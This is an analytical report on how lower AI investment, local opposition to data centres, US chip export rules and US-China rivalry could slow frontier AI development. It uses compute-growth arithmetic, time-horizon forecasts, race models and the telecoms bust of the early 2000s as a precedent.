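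## From less investment to slower frontier AI

A cut in AI investment usually reduces the compute in use by a smaller percentage, because each dollar buys more computation than it did a year earlier and older chips keep running. The effect on progress then depends on how developers use that compute.

### More compute from the same budget

The compute that companies buy each year grows with their spending and with the computation each dollar buys:

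growth in compute bought = growth in spending × growth in computation per dollar

In May 2026 the research group Epoch AI estimated that computation per dollar grows 1.37-fold a year, and Hao and Merrill (2026) use this figure in *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs*. At that rate, companies buy 2 × 1.37 = 2.74 times as much compute as the year before if they double their spending, and still buy 1.37 times as much if spending stays flat.

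Spending would have to fall by more than 27% (1 − 1/1.37) before companies bought less compute than the year before. The highest estimate of what five years of cancelled projects might remove was about a fifth of 2026 capex, so even losing all of that in one year would not be enough. The formula ignores higher borrowing costs, which would make the same chips more expensive.

A year's purchases also add to the compute companies already have. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025 and that companies installed 2.7 times as much new compute as in 2024. *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* puts the cumulative total at the equivalent of more than 15 million of Nvidia's widely used H100 chips.

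Suppose the stock is 15 million H100 equivalents and companies bought 10 million of them in the past year. With computation per dollar growing 1.37-fold, the stock would grow as follows (in millions):

| Spending | Now | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles every year | 15 | 42 | 117 | 323 |
| Stays flat | 15 | 29 | 47 | 73 |
| Halves once, then stays flat | 15 | 22 | 31 | 44 |

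Even if spending halves, the stock of compute nearly triples in three years. It shrinks only if companies retire more than they buy. The example leaves out retirements, which would be small at first. If chips last six years, those retired next year were bought when companies were buying far fewer.

Frontier developers could also increase their compute faster than the world's total grows by renting a larger share of it. Epoch AI finds that the five largest hyperscalers owned 71% of AI compute at the end of 2025, and the leading AI labs don't use most of the world's supply. OpenAI's compute grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025. If the world's stock grew only 1.5-fold, a lab would have to double its share to triple its compute. A lab that started with 10% could double its share at most three times.

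Investment cuts also take time to affect developers. OpenAI mostly rents its chips on long contracts, so they stay in use for several years, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. Anthropic buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, Tom's Hardware reports, so a cut in its orders today would mostly affect what it can train in 2028.

### Who gets the chips

A developer with less compute than it wanted can protect its next frontier model by moving chips away from serving customers or running smaller experiments. Anthropic's prospectus describes the company's compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads", so Anthropic can move much of it between uses.

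The table shows how the two largest independent developers have divided their spending. Tom's Hardware estimated the Anthropic research figures from the prospectus, and the OpenAI figures come from Jacobs's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it*.

| | Serving customers | Training, research and internal use |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, first half of 2025 | $1.02 billion | At least $1.20 billion |
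| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | $2.38 billion | At least $5.93 billion |
| OpenAI, 2024 | $2.65 billion | $7.81 billion |
| OpenAI, 2025 | $7.50 billion | $19.18 billion |

The OpenAI figures are its accounting totals for cost of revenue and for research and development, so they include salaries and other costs besides compute. OpenAI expects the balance between the two to stay similar. In early 2026 it planned to spend $665 billion on training and running models through 2030, including nearly $440 billion on training, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI adds $111 billion to its cash burn forecast*.

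Anthropic earned about $6.80 for every dollar it spent on serving customers in the first half of 2026, so it would probably first cut free access, which cost at most $640 million, or raise prices. Anthropic says demand already exceeds its compute, but it still uses most of that compute for research, so it seems willing to give up some sales.

Developers can also drop products. OpenAI shut down its Sora video model in 2026 and has concentrated on its main products, which Jacobs attributes partly to the cost of running AI at scale.

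Experiments are the largest reserve of compute that a developer could shift to training. One version of the model in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) assumes, based on an Epoch AI analysis of OpenAI's spending, that training takes only a tenth of a developer's research compute. Suppose a developer with a fixed supply of 100 units of compute uses 30 for customers, 63 for experiments and 7 to train its next model. It could triple the training run to 21 units by cutting experiments to 49, then triple it again to 63 by cutting experiments to 7. A third tripling would need 189 units, more than the developer has.

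A single training run is also cheap compared with the industry's total spending. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) put the compute cost of the largest runs at about $500 million and expect the next generation to cost $1 billion to $10 billion. Even $10 billion is 1.4% of the four biggest spenders' 2026 capex. A moderate fall in investment could therefore leave the next frontier model on schedule but delay later ones, because developers would have run fewer of the experiments that improve their methods.

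### How long a slowdown could delay AI

Whitfill and colleagues tried to estimate the delay in years. They measured progress by the 50% time horizon, a metric from the AI evaluation group METR. An AI system with a 50% time horizon of two hours completes about half of the software tasks that take a skilled professional two hours.

Their model has two equations:

Y = F(AC)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Y is the time horizon, C is the compute used for training, and A measures how good the algorithms are. Doubling A has the same effect as doubling training compute. The second equation describes how fast algorithms improve. E is the compute used for experiments, λ measures how much running more experiments helps, and β measures how much harder new ideas become to find.

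Dividing the second equation by A shows that algorithms grow at a rate proportional to E^λ/A^β. For that rate to stay constant, A^β has to grow as fast as E^λ, so in the long run:

growth rate of A = (λ/β) × growth rate of E

If training and experimental compute grow together, and if a 1% increase in training compute lengthens the time horizon by m%, then:

growth rate of Y = m × (1 + λ/β) × growth rate of compute

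The time horizon's growth rate is therefore proportional to that of compute. These are continuous growth rates, so at half the rate, compute would double each year instead of quadrupling, and would take two years to quadruple. A time horizon that used to double every 7 months would then double every 14.

The most important assumption is in the second equation, where only experimental compute improves algorithms, so adding researchers, human or AI, makes no difference. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption is contestable and rules out a rapid acceleration driven by software alone. When they add human researchers to the model, halving compute growth reduces time-horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%.

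They also checked that m stays roughly constant. The Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 model families each contain models of several sizes built with nearly the same algorithms. Across 30 data points, one common slope explained about 91% of the variation in time horizon within the groups, or 95% after an adjustment for how efficiently developers had used their training compute. They estimate m at about 0.45, so ten times the training compute gives a time horizon about 2.8 times as long. This support is modest because they inferred many of the time horizons from other benchmarks, and the gains seemed to level off in the largest models.

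The slowdown scenario is based on OpenAI's September 2025 spending forecast, in which compute grows at about its historical rate until around 2028 and then more slowly. After 2030, the scenario keeps growth at the 2029–30 rate. The delays are relative to a world in which compute keeps growing as it did from 2018 to 2025.

| Milestone | Delay |
|---|---|
| One-week tasks, 50% success | 2 years |
| One-month tasks, 50% success | 4 years (2033 instead of 2029) |
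| One-month tasks, 80% success | 7 years |
| One-week tasks, 50% success, if returns to compute diminish | 7 years |

A slowdown delays harder milestones more because they are more doublings away. If the doubling time rises from 7 months to 14, a milestone two doublings away arrives 14 months late, and one six doublings away arrives three and a half years late.

OpenAI planned this slowdown, so the delays don't reflect a funding crisis. If lenders and shareholders suddenly withdrew funding, compute growth could fall earlier and further.

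Some of the paper's inputs have since changed considerably. OpenAI told investors in February 2026 that its compute would cost about $600 billion, but a July presentation put the figure at $856 billion, according to *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (Stan, 2026). A higher total doesn't necessarily mean a shorter delay, because the model depends on year-to-year growth. If OpenAI brings spending forward, growth could be faster at first and slower later.

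Time horizons have also grown much faster than in the paper, which used a doubling time of seven months. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days, and the UK AI Security Institute later estimated a little over four months for the 80% time horizon. Time horizons that double every four months grow eightfold a year, compared with about 3.3-fold at the paper's rate.

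The model does not easily explain why growth in time horizons sped up so much. OpenAI's compute grew only about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, not much faster than its time horizon had grown in the paper's data. If time horizons grew strictly in proportion to compute, their growth should have sped up only slightly. Developers may have found better algorithms without running proportionally more experiments, or shifted compute to kinds of training that lengthen time horizons more.

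If the faster pace continued until spending slowed, it would also shorten the forecast delays, because AI systems would by then have passed more of the milestones, possibly including one-month tasks.

### When larger training runs stop paying

A developer might also stop increasing its training budget because it no longer expects a profit, even if investors would still pay. Hao and Merrill modelled when that would happen.

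In their model, a company with no competitors chooses the size of its AI model, the amount of training data, and how much output to sell. Larger models and more data improve quality, which raises the price customers will pay. But larger models cost more to train and run.

The result depends on how quickly customers lose interest in further improvements. Hao and Merrill describe this with a number γ. At γ = −1, equal improvements in quality keep adding equal amounts to the price. At γ = 0, each improvement adds less than the one before. They derive upper limits on how fast training spending can grow while still maximising profit, assuming that algorithms become three times as efficient every year:

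| | γ = −1 | γ = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Computation per dollar grows 1.37-fold a year | 7.59-fold a year | 4.11-fold a year |
| Computation per dollar stops growing | 4.66-fold a year | 3-fold a year |

The compute used for the largest training runs has been growing about fivefold a year. Hao and Merrill conclude that this growth is too fast at γ = 0 and breaks even at about γ = −0.77, so it pays only if customers value further improvements almost as much as earlier ones. They also conclude that it would not pay at all if hardware stopped improving.

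However, their limits apply to spending in dollars, while the fivefold figure is for computation. At 1.37 times more computation per dollar, fivefold growth in compute requires spending to grow only about 3.65-fold (5/1.37), which is within the limit even at γ = 0. If hardware stopped improving, continued 3.65-fold spending growth would exceed the limit at γ = 0 but not at γ = −1.

Correcting the units doesn't show that current spending is profitable. The figures are upper limits, and Hao and Merrill think further work could lower them. The figures also leave out competition, which might push companies to spend more than a monopolist would.

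The model suggests that slower hardware progress would reduce compute, both because each dollar would buy less of it than expected and because companies would have less reason to increase spending.

If training data were scarce, the most profitable training budget would instead grow with the square of the available data and shrink as hardware improved. If the data stopped growing and computation per dollar kept rising 1.37-fold a year, that budget would fall by 27% a year. If data kept growing 2.5-fold a year, the recent rate reported by Bengio and colleagues, the budget could still rise about 4.6-fold a year (2.5²/1.37).

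Bengio and colleagues see weak revenue as a more direct threat to investment. If hundreds of billions of dollars of spending does not bring in enough revenue, companies may cut back sharply, which could cap AI capabilities. If training compute kept growing fivefold a year, training runs in 2030 could use about 3,000 times as much compute as five years earlier. With a flat budget, hardware improvements of 37% a year would allow less than a fivefold increase over the same period (1.37^5 ≈ 4.8).

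The *International AI Safety Report* also presents four scenarios for 2030 from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. The OECD considers it plausible that AI progress will stall, slow, continue or speed up. Progress could stall because of a large drop in investment, diminishing returns or a lack of new algorithms. In the slowdown scenario, investors see lower returns and developers find it harder to keep scaling up.

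### Better algorithms instead of more chips

If budgets stopped growing, most further progress would have to come from algorithms. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report mostly by Google DeepMind researchers, multiplies long-run growth of about 1.5-fold a year from hardware, 2.5-fold from investment and 3-fold from algorithms to get about 11-fold a year. Without growth in investment, the total would be 4.5-fold a year, which is still rapid.

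They calculate that the compute cost of a fixed AI task would then fall at least fourfold a year, so a task that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found in *The Price of Progress* that the price of a given benchmark score fell even faster, 5-fold to 10-fold a year, although developers set many of the new records with more expensive models. A freeze in spending would therefore do little to stop today's capabilities from becoming cheap and widespread, even if it delayed new ones.

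*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) compares developers on fixed budgets with rivals whose budgets keep growing. Both benefit from better hardware and shared algorithms. The gap between them eventually closes on a test with a maximum score, because nobody can score above 100%, but it persists on the time horizon, which has no maximum.

This comparison applies better to one developer running short of money than to an industry-wide spending freeze. A developer on a fixed budget can copy methods that richer rivals discover, but if every budget stops growing, nobody is paying for larger experiments. Fogelson and colleagues also note that some new algorithms help more at larger scale, so part of the measured progress may have depended on growing budgets.

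The table shows roughly how large this effect is. Under a common scaling law, Fogelson and colleagues estimate that halving a model's error rate takes about 90 times as much training compute, or an equivalent improvement in algorithms. The calculations assume that training compute now grows 5-fold a year and algorithms improve 3-fold. In the third row, algorithmic progress slows in proportion to compute growth, as Whitfill and colleagues' model implies.

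| | Yearly growth in training compute | Yearly improvement in algorithms | Years to halve errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current trends | 5 | 3 | 1.7 |
| Flat spending, algorithms unaffected | 1.37 | 3 | 3.2 |
| Flat spending, algorithms slow with compute | 1.37 | 1.24 | 8.5 |
| Flat spending, algorithms speed up enough to compensate | 1.37 | 11 | 1.7 |

At first, the delay would be smaller than in the second and third rows, because developers could move compute from other uses and the installed stock would still be growing faster than 1.37-fold.

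The case in the last row might be possible if AI systems did much of the research. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models this with a fixed stock of chips. When AI researchers make the software more efficient, the same chips can do more research, which can improve the software further. On this view, a freeze in spending might barely slow a developer that already had enough chips and capable enough AI.

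Critics reply that researchers also need compute to test their ideas. *Efficiency vs Capability* leaves this out and considers only the question of when AI can replace human thinking. If a new training method works differently in large models than in small ones, even a million automated researchers would have to wait for a large experiment to finish.

Economists express the disagreement as an elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. If it is high, more research labour can make up for less compute, but if it is near zero, extra researchers achieve little without more compute. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimated the elasticity from data on frontier developers, using two models. Labour and compute were strong substitutes in the basic model, but the elasticity was about zero in the second, which allowed for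 frontier experiments becoming larger over time. The data on wages and research compute were limited, so the result depends heavily on which model is right.

The faster growth in time horizons since 2024 is some evidence against a strict link between compute and progress. But compute was growing quickly throughout that period, so the trend is weak evidence of what would happen if compute stopped growing. Even if AI could replace experiments, other shortages might hold back research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists human labour for tasks that AI can't do, good data, and compute for running the AI researchers themselves. The need for compute to run AI researchers could make a freeze in spending harder to overcome, because a developer would have to take chips from its customers or its training runs to give those researchers more.

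## Whether the limits hold under rivalry and after a bust

A ban on data centres or a funding squeeze may slow frontier AI only temporarily. Competition with China could persuade governments to lift limits on building, and investors could return after a bust.

### The China argument in Washington

In 2025 American politicians were already using competition with China to argue against strict AI regulation. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes a Senate hearing that May where Republican Ted Cruz said "America has to beat China in the AI race" and Democrat Maria Cantwell agreed that "we want to win against China". OpenAI's Sam Altman asked the senators for "sensible regulation that does not slow us down".

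In 2026 they applied the same argument to data centres. When New York paused large projects in July, Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the decision "backwards" and Senator John Fetterman, a Democrat, warned that "China wins" (Bennett, *New York's AI data center pause sparks warnings*, 2026). Two former senators, one from each party, urged Congress to avoid a "misguided panic" in Roll Call's *Trump-Xi summit underscores risk of outright data center bans* (2026).

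President Trump made the argument himself on November 20, saying "Whoever wins SI, wins" and using his administration's term for AI, "Super Intelligence" (Gulf News' *Trump threatens 'tremendous tax' on US companies building data centres overseas*). He told communities to make developers pay them but not to shut data centres off. He justified his threat to tax US companies that build data centres abroad by saying that China would "take all of them". According to AP's *US tech companies that build AI data centers in other countries*, he hadn't yet told his officials about the plan.

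Some in the industry blame China for the opposition to data centres. Axios' *China fueling U.S. data center resistance, AI groups claim* (2026) describes anti-data-centre pages aimed at Americans but run from Bangladesh. It also reports that people in the AI community admitted China wasn't the only cause. In Semafor's *China becomes a scapegoat for US data center backlash*, experts called the theory far-fetched. One of them, Samm Sacks of the think tank New America, thought Chinese state media was probably exploiting an existing division.

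In *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, Sacks also told Transformer why such claims appeal: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done." That may be true of Congress, but voters have been harder to persuade.

### Whether the argument makes people accept the costs

Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) found that 43% of Americans consider it extremely or very important that the United States leads in AI. But when pollsters make people choose, more of them put local concerns first. Rainey Center's *Data Centers* (2026) found that in May, 48% of voters wanted to prioritise local electricity and water even if more data centres went overseas, while 28% wanted to make building at home easier. The gap had doubled since February, from 10 points to 20. A June poll reported in Power 107's *Poll* found that 54% thought data centres weren't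 worth the strain on local infrastructure, while 29% considered them important for national security and competing with China.

The pattern is similar for AI regulation. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports that a majority of voters preferred stricter rules even if China took the lead, although most in an earlier survey also wanted to protect the US lead.

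These polls don't show whether hearing the argument changes anyone's mind. In May the Rainey Center, which looks for messages that win support for data centres, asked people whether each of eight arguments made them more likely to support construction. The argument that China would otherwise win the AI arms race had a net score of +30, but the weakest of the eight still scored +24. With no control group, these scores could reflect little more than politeness. In July the centre tested nine arguments against each other in pairs. The jobs argument won 65% of its pairings and the arms race argument won 40%, according to Rainey Center's *Jobs Wins the Argument* (2026).

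Randomised experiments are better evidence, but the closest one was run in Germany. Heering and Voeten reminded some Germans of the case for digital sovereignty, or national control over computing, and found that this raised support for more data centres only marginally (*How Sovereign Control, Decarbonization, and Energy Costs Shape Public Support*). The operator's nationality mattered much more. People strongly preferred German or European companies to American or Chinese ones, and the effect was large even compared with that of a substantial rise in electricity prices. Rivalry may therefore have more effect on whose data centres people accept than on how many.

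GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* reports an older American experiment on military AI. Reading that the United States should invest heavily to stay ahead of China barely changed people's views, but reading that an arms race could lead to a catastrophic war reduced agreement with more military investment by 27%. No American experiment seems to have tested the argument about staying ahead of China on people who would bear the costs of a data centre. The experiments the University of Virginia lists tested other things, such as which community investments people prefer.

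The argument also depends on voters thinking that AI helps the country compete, and many don't. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found that the share of people who expect AI to harm US competition with China is 38 percentage points higher than the share who expect it to help.

For now, rivalry seems more likely to weaken the limits by prompting federal action than by winning over local voters. A frightening event could change their minds, as the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979 seems to have changed American views on defence spending.

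### What limits compute in China

Alibaba and Tencent also pay for AI compute largely from their own businesses, and they too have begun to spend more than those businesses bring in. City News Service's *As the Cost of Building AI Soars* gives their results for the third quarter of 2026:

| | Capex (billion yuan) | Free cash flow (billion yuan) |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | 50.5 | −34.5 |
| Tencent | 81.4 | −69.0 |

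Their combined capex was about $20 billion, roughly a tenth of what the four biggest American spenders invested. Their combined cash deficit was about $15 billion, more than half that of the four American companies, so they are overspending far more for their size. Part of Tencent's deficit came from prepaying for computing power, which may not recur every quarter. Neither company is slowing down. Investors have been much harsher on smaller developers, and shares in MiniMax and Zhipu have fallen to about a tenth of their peak.

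For Chinese companies, chips are probably a tighter limit than money. They had been getting around US export controls by renting Nvidia chips in other countries, mainly in Southeast Asia. A rule issued on November 16 requires data centres worldwide to have a US licence before providing large amounts of advanced computing power to companies based in China. In October, the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimated that such rentals could make up about a third of China's AI compute by the end of 2027, according to CNA's *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout*.

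The effects appeared quickly. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the company's next model would take longer to train (Ganglani, 2026, *Alibaba and Tencent put their faith in Chinese chips*). Another developer, Moonshot AI, warned that the time between its major models could grow from six months to more than a year. Tencent may move up to half of its Nvidia budget to Chinese suppliers, but those suppliers can't keep up with demand (Hindustan Times, *Tencent, Alibaba, ByteDance shift AI chip spending to Chinese alternatives*). Alibaba may have to shrink a plan for 20 gigawatts of data centres until its own chips are ready, according to the newsletter article *Alibaba Cloud* (Sean, 2026).

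Governments in China also build and subsidise compute, but many local governments are short of money. Their income from land sales fell from about 8.7 trillion yuan in 2021 to about 4.9 trillion in 2024, and in November 2024 the national legislature backed a 10 trillion yuan plan to refinance their hidden debts. Guizhou, a data-centre hub, is one of the most indebted provinces. Local debt may mostly prevent wasteful building, since Chinese press reports in early 2025 suggested that up to 80% of newly built computing capacity was idle. Local debt matters less to frontier developers, which rely on company money, and the central government can still borrow.

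Chinese residents have much less power than Americans to stop a project because they can't force a referendum or vote out the officials who approve it. Protests have occasionally succeeded. In 2007 thousands marched against a chemical plant in Xiamen, and the authorities moved it to another city. But the state sets household electricity prices and keeps them low, so a data centre is less likely to cause the rise in bills that angers Americans.

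### If the brakes bind one side harder

Public opposition therefore restrains the United States more, while chip shortages restrain China more. The usual objection to American limits is that China would take advantage of them. The American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, argued in 2025 that a unilateral moratorium on superintelligence would "hand an enormous advantage to China", citing Alibaba's plan to invest more than $53 billion. If China caught up, Congress might override state and local limits, much as Germany loosened its debt brake to rearm.

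China would probably not catch up quickly. Even if the four American companies halved their capex, they would still spend about five times as much as Alibaba and Tencent. Including ByteDance and other Chinese companies narrows that gap, but they face the same chip shortage, so a slowdown in American building wouldn't by itself give them more chips.

Some recent models of an AI race challenge the objection more directly. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that each choose whether to race to superintelligence or pause to make it safer. A state that pauses can still get there first, but racing improves its chances. If a racing state wins, it has a 15% chance of losing control of the system, which harms both states.

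A safe win is worth 1, and C is the cost of losing control on the same scale. If the rival pauses, a state does best to pause too when:

C ≥ (W/0.15) × (1 − e^(−B)) × L − 1

W is the winner's advantage, from 0 to 1. L is the state's chance of losing if both act alike, and B is how much racing helps. If the rival races, pausing requires a higher cost:

C ≥ (0.85W/0.15) × (e^B − 1) × L − 1

The table uses these formulas to show which values of C produce each outcome when B is 1.5, one of the cases Roussel and colleagues consider.

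| | Both race | Only the leader pauses | Either both race or both pause | Both pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly matched, winner takes all | Below 1.6 | Never | 1.6 to 8.9 | Above 8.9 |
| Leader has an 88% chance of winning, winner takes all | Below 1.4 | 1.4 to 3.6 | Never | Above 3.6 |
| Evenly matched, a safe loser keeps 30% of the value | Below 0.8 | Never | 0.8 to 5.9 | Above 5.9 |

Suppose losing control is five times as bad as winning safely is good. If one state is clearly ahead, both pause. If they are evenly matched, they might both pause or both race, depending on whether they trust each other.

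Roussel and colleagues model only pauses that states choose. If their result also holds for involuntary limits, a squeeze that eliminated the American lead could make a later agreement harder to reach. Chip controls that widened the lead could make an agreement easier to reach, but if C were between 1.4 and 3.6, the weaker state would keep racing anyway.

The model shows that self-interest can favour restraint, but not that it does so today. It has two rational players who choose once, and it leaves out elections and rival companies within each country. States also act on the cost they perceive, which Roussel and colleagues argue is rising. But much of their evidence dates from 2023 and 2024, including President Biden's executive order on AI safety, which Trump revoked in January 2025. Two of the researchers are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against superintelligence.

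*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) reaches a similar conclusion from a premise used to justify racing, that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage. If that is true, rivals might attack to stop a country from building it, and losing control of it would threaten the country that built it. States would then prefer mutual restraint and race only if they expected others to. A shortage of money does little to create trust that others will hold back, because a rival would expect the race to resume once the money returned.

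### What happened after the telecoms bust

In the late 1990s, US telecoms companies borrowed heavily to lay fibre-optic cable for internet traffic that grew more slowly than they had expected. Their annual investment then fell from around $120 billion in 2000 to around $60 billion in 2003. More than 20 companies went bankrupt. The largest, WorldCom, had over $100 billion of assets when it failed in July 2002.

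Most of the fibre was unused, and estimates at the time put the share in service at 5% or less. Buyers could get it very cheaply. Global Crossing, which owned a worldwide network, went bankrupt with about $12 billion of debt, and a Singaporean company paid $250 million for a stake of just over 60%.

The bust halved investment for years. Investment began to grow again in about 2004, but in 2022 it was still only about $102 billion, below its peak even before adjusting for inflation. People kept using more of the network, though, and the number of high-speed internet lines in the United States rose from 7 million at the end of 2000 to 28 million at the end of 2003.

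AI chips would be a much poorer bargain after a bust than fibre was. Fibre lasts for decades, and new equipment at each end lets the same cable carry more data. If computation per dollar keeps growing by 37% a year, chips sold in three years will provide about 2.6 times as much computation per dollar as today's (1.37³). A three-year-old chip would then be worth at most 39% of its original price, and probably less because it would use more electricity for the same work. Buildings and power connections would keep their value longer, but they account for only about a third of spending.

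An AI bust could also have a different cause from the fibre bust. Data centres are nearly full, so if lenders withdrew while demand stayed strong, most chips would keep running under new owners. If customers lost interest in AI, chips might sit idle as the fibre did, and lose value much faster than it did.

AI developers could recover from a bust faster than telecoms investment did. Suppose training budgets were cut for three years and then returned to their old level. Hardware would be 2.6 times as good per dollar, and algorithms would be between 1.9 times (1.24³) and 27 times (3³) as efficient, based on the previous section's two rates for flat spending. The first training run after the bust would be equivalent to one with 5 to 70 times the computation of the last run before it. That would still be less than uninterrupted growth would have produced, but the jump from one model to the next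 could be unusually large.

### Who would be left

A credit squeeze would probably remove neoclouds and smaller developers first. Lenders already charge them far more than they charge the hyperscalers, and the falls at MiniMax and Zhipu suggest the same pattern in China.

There is historical evidence that the survivors would then grow through takeovers. After the telecoms bust, regional phone companies with steady income from their customers bought famous companies. SBC took over AT&T in 2005, and Verizon bought MCI, WorldCom's successor, in 2006.

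Estimates of how concentrated compute would become are more speculative. The five largest hyperscalers owned 71% of compute at the end of 2025. If they increased their compute by half while everyone else stopped building, their share would rise to 79%. If they also bought half of the others' chips, it would reach 89%. Developers with plenty of cash, such as Anthropic, might outbid them, and competition authorities could block some purchases. The hyperscalers also have cash deficits, so a squeeze that began with their shareholders might leave them unable to buy much.

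There is little evidence on whether developers would cut safety work along with everything else. During the technology layoffs of 2022 and 2023, Microsoft disbanded one of its AI ethics teams and Twitter dismissed most of its own. These cuts show that such teams aren't protected from layoffs, but the two teams mostly worked on fairness and product harms, and Microsoft kept other staff working on responsible AI.

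The rest is conjecture. Safety research competes with training and customer use for chips, and it seldom brings in revenue quickly, so a developer short of compute might cut it early. It might instead keep the tests that regulators or large customers require and cut longer-term research. Independent safety groups could also lose funding, because some of their main donors hold much of their wealth in technology shares.

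### How an agreed limit would differ

Funding tightens when investors doubt that AI will be profitable. If a developer then built a far more capable and profitable system, investment would probably recover. Financial limits are therefore likely to be weakest when AI is advancing fastest, which is when a safety limit would matter most. Governments could instead set a limit in advance and tie it to what AI systems can do, though they would have to recognise the danger in time and resist pressure to make exceptions.

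Lenders also decide what to cut based on credit risk. They may refuse a neocloud that runs hospital software while a hyperscaler finances the world's largest training run from its own earnings. An agreement could instead restrict the largest training runs and leave most other uses alone. Slowing the experiments that improve algorithms would be harder, because many of them are small.

A squeeze doesn't produce the evidence needed to verify an agreement. Company accounts show how much a business spends on chips, but not what it uses them for. Satellites can find large data centres, and the licences the United States now requires for foreign data centres could help show who rents computing power from them. Katzke and Futerman think verification is feasible because a superintelligence project would look very different from civilian AI and wouldn't be part of the ordinary economy. That seems doubtful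 while companies train frontier models in the same data centres that serve their customers. Inspectors would need to know what the chips were running, and developers have commercial and security reasons to keep that secret.
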